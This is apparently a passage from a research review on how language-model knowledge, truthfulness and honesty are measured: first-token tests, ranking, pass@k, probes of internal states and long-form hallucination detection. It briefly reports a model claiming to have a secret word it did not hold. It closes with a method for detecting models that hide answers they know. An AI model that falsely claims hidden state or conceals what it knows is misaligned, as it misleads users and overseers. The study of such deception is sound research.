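The model's state depends only on the tokens it has processed, and these are the same in every run of the game up to the final question. If the model answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference arose when it sampled the final answer, not when it wrote "DONE". Even answering 7 in every run wouldn't prove that the model chose it at the start, because the final question adds new tokens and so changes the state before the model answers.

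Shkolnikov ran a version of this game with ten numbered options on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After "DONE", the models' later answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. When a sampled choice became part of the conversation, later answers followed it about 99% of the time. The models could therefore keep to a choice once it was in the text, but telling them to choose secretly had not made them choose.

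*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a similar case. GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word and told the player the word had no A. When asked to be honest, it said it had no stored word. That admission is also a later report, so it is no better evidence than the original claim. The argument from identical states doesn't depend on either statement.

The argument rules out a choice specific to one run, but not a preference. A model may favour 7 in every run, and its state after "DONE" may already contain that tendency.

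This limits what a pre-reasoning probe can find. Before the first reasoning token, the state is the same in every run of a given prompt. Cox and colleagues sampled their responses randomly, so if a model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no" to the same prompt, the state at the colon couldn't show which answer a particular run would reach. Likewise, in the actress question, responses that continue with "Mia" and with "Robin" share the same state up to position 34, so GPT-3.5 can't have chosen Mia Sara by that point and had only assigned a probability to each name.

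## What whole-answer tests change about knowledge and truthfulness

A model can give the right name some probability and still answer wrongly, so whether it "knows" the answer depends on the definition. Researchers use at least five working definitions of knowing a fact, and a model can count as knowing the answer to a question under one definition but not under another.

Suppose Nora Whitlock wrote a novel called *The Salt Harbour*. When asked for the author, a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Nora" as the first token, 0.25 to "James", and no more than 0.05 to any other token. The most probable complete answers are Nora Ellis (0.30), James Hale (0.25), Nora Whitlock (0.06), Peter Lowe (0.04) and Ruth Grant (0.02). A probe of the model's internal state scores these five names for correctness and ranks Nora Whitlock first.

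| Definition of knowing | Result | Does the model know the author? |
|---|---|---|
| The right first token ranks first | "Nora" leads | yes |
| Greedy decoding gives the right answer | The model writes "Nora Ellis" | no |
| The right answer is more probable than the wrong ones | Whitlock beats two of the four wrong names | partly |
| At least one of $k$ samples is right (pass@k) | The chance is 6% for one sample, 63% for 16 and 99.8% for 100 | depends on $k$ |
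| A probe picks out the right answer | Whitlock scores highest | yes |

The "yes" from the first-token test is weak evidence because three quarters of the probability of "Nora" comes from "Nora Ellis". Adding up accepted first tokens, as in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, would also count the full 0.40 toward "Nora Whitlock". The probe has a different weakness, because someone had to supply the name "Nora Whitlock" before the probe could score it.

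### Ranking complete answers

The most carefully worked-out ranking definition comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question $q$, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

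Here $A$ is the set of correct answers, $W$ is the set of incorrect ones, and $S$ is any method of scoring an answer. For *The Salt Harbour*, $K$ is 0.5 when $S$ is the answer's probability and 1 when $S$ is the probe's score. Gekhman and colleagues call a $K$ of 1 full knowledge. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

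One study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples, had a judge model grade them, and added the gold answer if the model had never produced it. They then compared four ways of scoring the answers. Three used output probabilities: the answer's probability, its length-normalised version, and P(True). The fourth used a linear probe applied to the model's internal state after the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

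The probe had the highest average $K$ for all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best probability score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
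|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. $K$ depends only on the ranking, so full knowledge in this sense is compatible with low confidence. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, which may have helped the probe.

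The most surprising result is that the probe sometimes ranked the correct answer first even though the model never wrote it. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the gold answer was added to those samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. In 7.2% of all questions, the gold answer ranked first this way and also had a probability below 1%.

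This is good evidence that models can recognise some answers they practically never generate, but weaker evidence that they have stored the particular fact. Samples of obscure authors probably include invented names, while the gold answer is always real, and a probe might partly be detecting that difference. A useful control would add wrong candidates taken from the gold answers to other questions about the same relation, as Ruscio and Thompson did with their decoy tokens.

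The probe also helped only a little in answering questions. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of them, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. At least one sample was right for 44.3% of questions, so the probe's top choice was wrong for nearly half of the questions that had a correct sample. Adding the gold answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

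### How much of the knowledge is hidden

A probe may outperform a model's answers simply because the model is biased towards one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" separated them with an AUC of 0.89. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured "YES" even for invalid ones. Shifting the threshold on the difference by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

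So most of what looked hidden was already in the output scores. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over those scores shrank to 0.008. But these tests used logic problems, not facts. A shifted threshold also can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order.

A better probability score might have narrowed the gap, though. Gekhman and colleagues define P(True) as the probability of "True" alone, and Guo and colleagues found that comparing "True" with "False" works much better in the Qwen3 models.

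Another objection, from Villuri and colleagues, is that when models write their own answers, a simple classifier using ten visible features of the answer's text can match or beat the probes. A probe that detects only how wrong answers usually look would still seem to reveal knowledge.

This doesn't apply equally to all probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of short true and false statements, with no access to a model. In one test of transfer, from comparisons of numbers to Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 49%, which is chance, while published probes on Llama 2 models scored 97%. Wording therefore can't explain that result, but the statements were short and uniform, unlike the answers models write.

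### Stored facts and failed recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models without examining their internal states, which let them include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, with and without thinking (written or hidden reasoning before the answer), and a judge model graded the complete answers.

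They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. The model sees the source text up to the missing name, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it without thinking first. More than half of the gradable answers must be right in at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, a fact must pass the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

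GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models available at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of all facts without thinking, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with thinking. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main bottleneck for strong models.

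The definitions of "encode" and "know" account for some of the gap. If every question had an independent 90% chance of passing, the model would encode 99% of the facts, because one success in two is enough, but know only 66%, because that requires four out of four. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. The long passage may also let a model infer an answer that it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers.

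Comparisons that use the same test for different facts are more convincing. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed ones, a gap of five points. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed ones, a gap of 21 points. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts with direct questions but 74% with reversed ones. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

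Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference supports the view that thinking helps models find stored facts, though some inference from related facts would produce a similar pattern.

### Lucky guesses

The main objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one success is

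$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that guesses at random among 1,000 record labels has a 63% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 samples. In *Inside-Out*, 44.3% of questions had at least one correct sample, but guessing could account for many of them, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge.

Requiring consistency removes most of this luck. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt gets at least one of eight answers right 83% of the time, but at least five right only 1% of the time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue for repeated trials on benchmarks. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) applies a related rule to open questions, using a fact in its experiments only if the model correctly answers two wordings of the question.

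Consistently correct answers can still be guesses, however. A model that always answers "English" when asked for an unfamiliar actor's mother tongue will be consistently right about many actors. Testing relations that are hard to guess helps more with this problem than drawing extra samples.

How we interpret the first-token cueing results also depends on the criterion for counting a fact as stored. Sok and colleagues count a fact as stored if at least one of 16 sampled answers with reasoning is right, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues require a majority of correct answers and exclude reasoning, so one success in 16 shows only that a model can reach the answer.

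Ranking has the opposite bias to pass@k. Extra samples can only raise a model's pass@k score, but in ranking they add wrong candidates that the right answer must beat. Ranking is therefore a stricter test, provided that the wrong candidates are plausible.

### Which token the probe reads

When a model answers in a sentence, a researcher who uses a probe must decide where to read the internal state. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer freely on ten datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they call "Hartford" the exact answer. Reading the state at its last token gave the best results. The AUCs for the two instruction-tuned models include:

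| What the detector reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| State at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| State at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer, without a probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

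A probe at the end of the question can only estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly. By the last token of the answer, the model's state can reflect the whole name. This probably explains why Orgad and colleagues got better results at the last token than at the first answer token, which other names may share. Snel and Oh found the first token most informative, but they measured the model's uncertainty before it chose that token, not its state after it had written the name.

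For Llama 3, the probe beat the lowest logit by only 0.04 on TriviaQA, which fits the small amount of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in their Llama model. Position doesn't affect every conclusion, either. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) repeated its experiments at three positions in 12 models and found consistent trends.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset often scored above chance on another, but rarely better than the output logits alone. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

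They also sampled 30 answers per question to sort the errors into types. A probe could identify questions to which the model gave many different answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Probes like this are therefore least reliable for the errors that repeated sampling also misses.

### The same fact in a longer answer

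People often ask for several facts at once. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models give the same facts correctly when asked for them separately and together. They wrote 600 long requests, each containing five related questions, and also asked the 3,000 questions separately. A judge model graded the answers of 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

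Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. For nearly every model, the two verdicts agreed on 73% to 78% of the facts. Facts that a model got wrong both times count as agreement, even if its two wrong answers were different. The researchers therefore also report a signed score, which is the average over all facts of 1 for a fact that is right both times, −1 for a fact that is wrong both times, and 0 otherwise. This score was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51.

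Together, the two scores show how many facts the model gets right in both the short and long answers. A model with 75% agreement and a signed score of −0.25 gets 25% of the facts right both times and 50% wrong both times. If it gets another 15% right only when asked separately, then 40% of its short answers are right, but more than a third of those facts are wrong in the long answer.

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Later facts may also have been harder, because a language model wrote each set of questions from an article and may have started with the most obvious facts. Short-answer accuracy at each position would show how much of the fall comes from the answer's length.

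Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe these runs as self-reinforcing, but these figures don't show that one answer affects the next. Half the topics came from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones, so a run of correct answers may only reflect a popular topic. To test whether errors cause further errors, a researcher could replace one correct fact in a response with a false one and let the model continue.

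The researchers also identified, for each answer token in four small Qwen models, a small set of internal components that could reproduce most of the token's score. They then compared the sets for matching tokens in the short and long answers. The sets overlapped more for facts the models got right both times than for facts they got right only once (0.32 against 0.27, where 1 means identical sets). The difference is statistically clear but small, and it doesn't show whether different processing caused the errors.

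### Truthfulness probes on long text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested whether probes trained on short answers work on longer text. They had models write long factual responses and used Claude with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on TriviaQA answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Training on more short answers didn't close this gap. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 AUC on short answers.

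Output probabilities transferred even less well. With the same model, entropy detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.94 on TriviaQA but 0.74 on long responses. A linear probe trained on both kinds of text scored 0.92 and 0.85, respectively. The success of first-token entropy on short questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on long answers.

The best probes, trained together with small additions to the model's weights, found only about 70% of unsupported names when they wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. Some of these errors may come from the labels. When errors were planted as a check, the labelling system found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged names.

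Results from other tests are mixed. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that its signals also work on generated answers, dialogues and summaries. However, its method reads the model's state at a single "Yes" or "No" label after the whole text, so it doesn't identify which name is false. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical answers mostly still worked when the linguistic register changed, but failed on negated statements and on text from a different collection.

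### Knowledge, truthfulness and honesty

An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model holds to be true. Nora Whitlock wrote *The Salt Harbour*, so if the model holds that Nora Ellis wrote it and says so, its answer is false but honest. If the model guesses "Nora Whitlock", its answer is true, but it doesn't know that Whitlock is the author. A researcher needs separate evidence of what the model holds to be true before calling an answer dishonest, and the five definitions of knowledge can disagree about what the model holds.

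| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right first token | The model is likely to begin correctly | Which answer follows |
| Right greedy answer | The model answers this prompt truthfully | Other wordings and longer requests |
| Right answers across wordings and directions | Reliable knowledge of the fact | Consistent lucky guesses |
| One right answer in $k$ samples | The model can reach the answer | Whether it can tell that the answer is right |
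| Right answer ranked first | The model favours it over the listed alternatives | Whether it would ever write it |
| Successful probe | The internal state contains information about correctness | Whether the model uses that information |
| Right answers in long responses | Truthfulness in that format | What the model holds when it errs |

Early probe studies often did not distinguish these clearly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a probe that told true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, and treats such results as evidence that models have self-knowledge. Ruscio and Thompson, by contrast, warn against treating a readable token as a belief, partly because their reading methods often disagreed about the same fact.

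Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model detected false names in another model's text almost as well as in text from the model it was on. Such a probe is useful for checking truthfulness, but it can't show that the model that wrote the text held information different from what it wrote.

A gap between a model's internal states and its answers isn't enough to establish dishonesty either. The Qwen model that always answered "YES" contained information that could have corrected its answers, but a badly placed threshold explains those answers without any concealment.

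*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a more direct test, comparing models that withhold an answer with models that have lost it. The method shows a model a question with candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for known facts and 0.28 to 0.40 for unknown facts, where chance is 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew. When further training removed the knowledge, recognition fell to the level of facts the model had never known. The comparison can therefore separate hiding from ignorance, at least when the right answer is among the candidates, but it doesn't establish that a model could have recalled the answer without seeing it.
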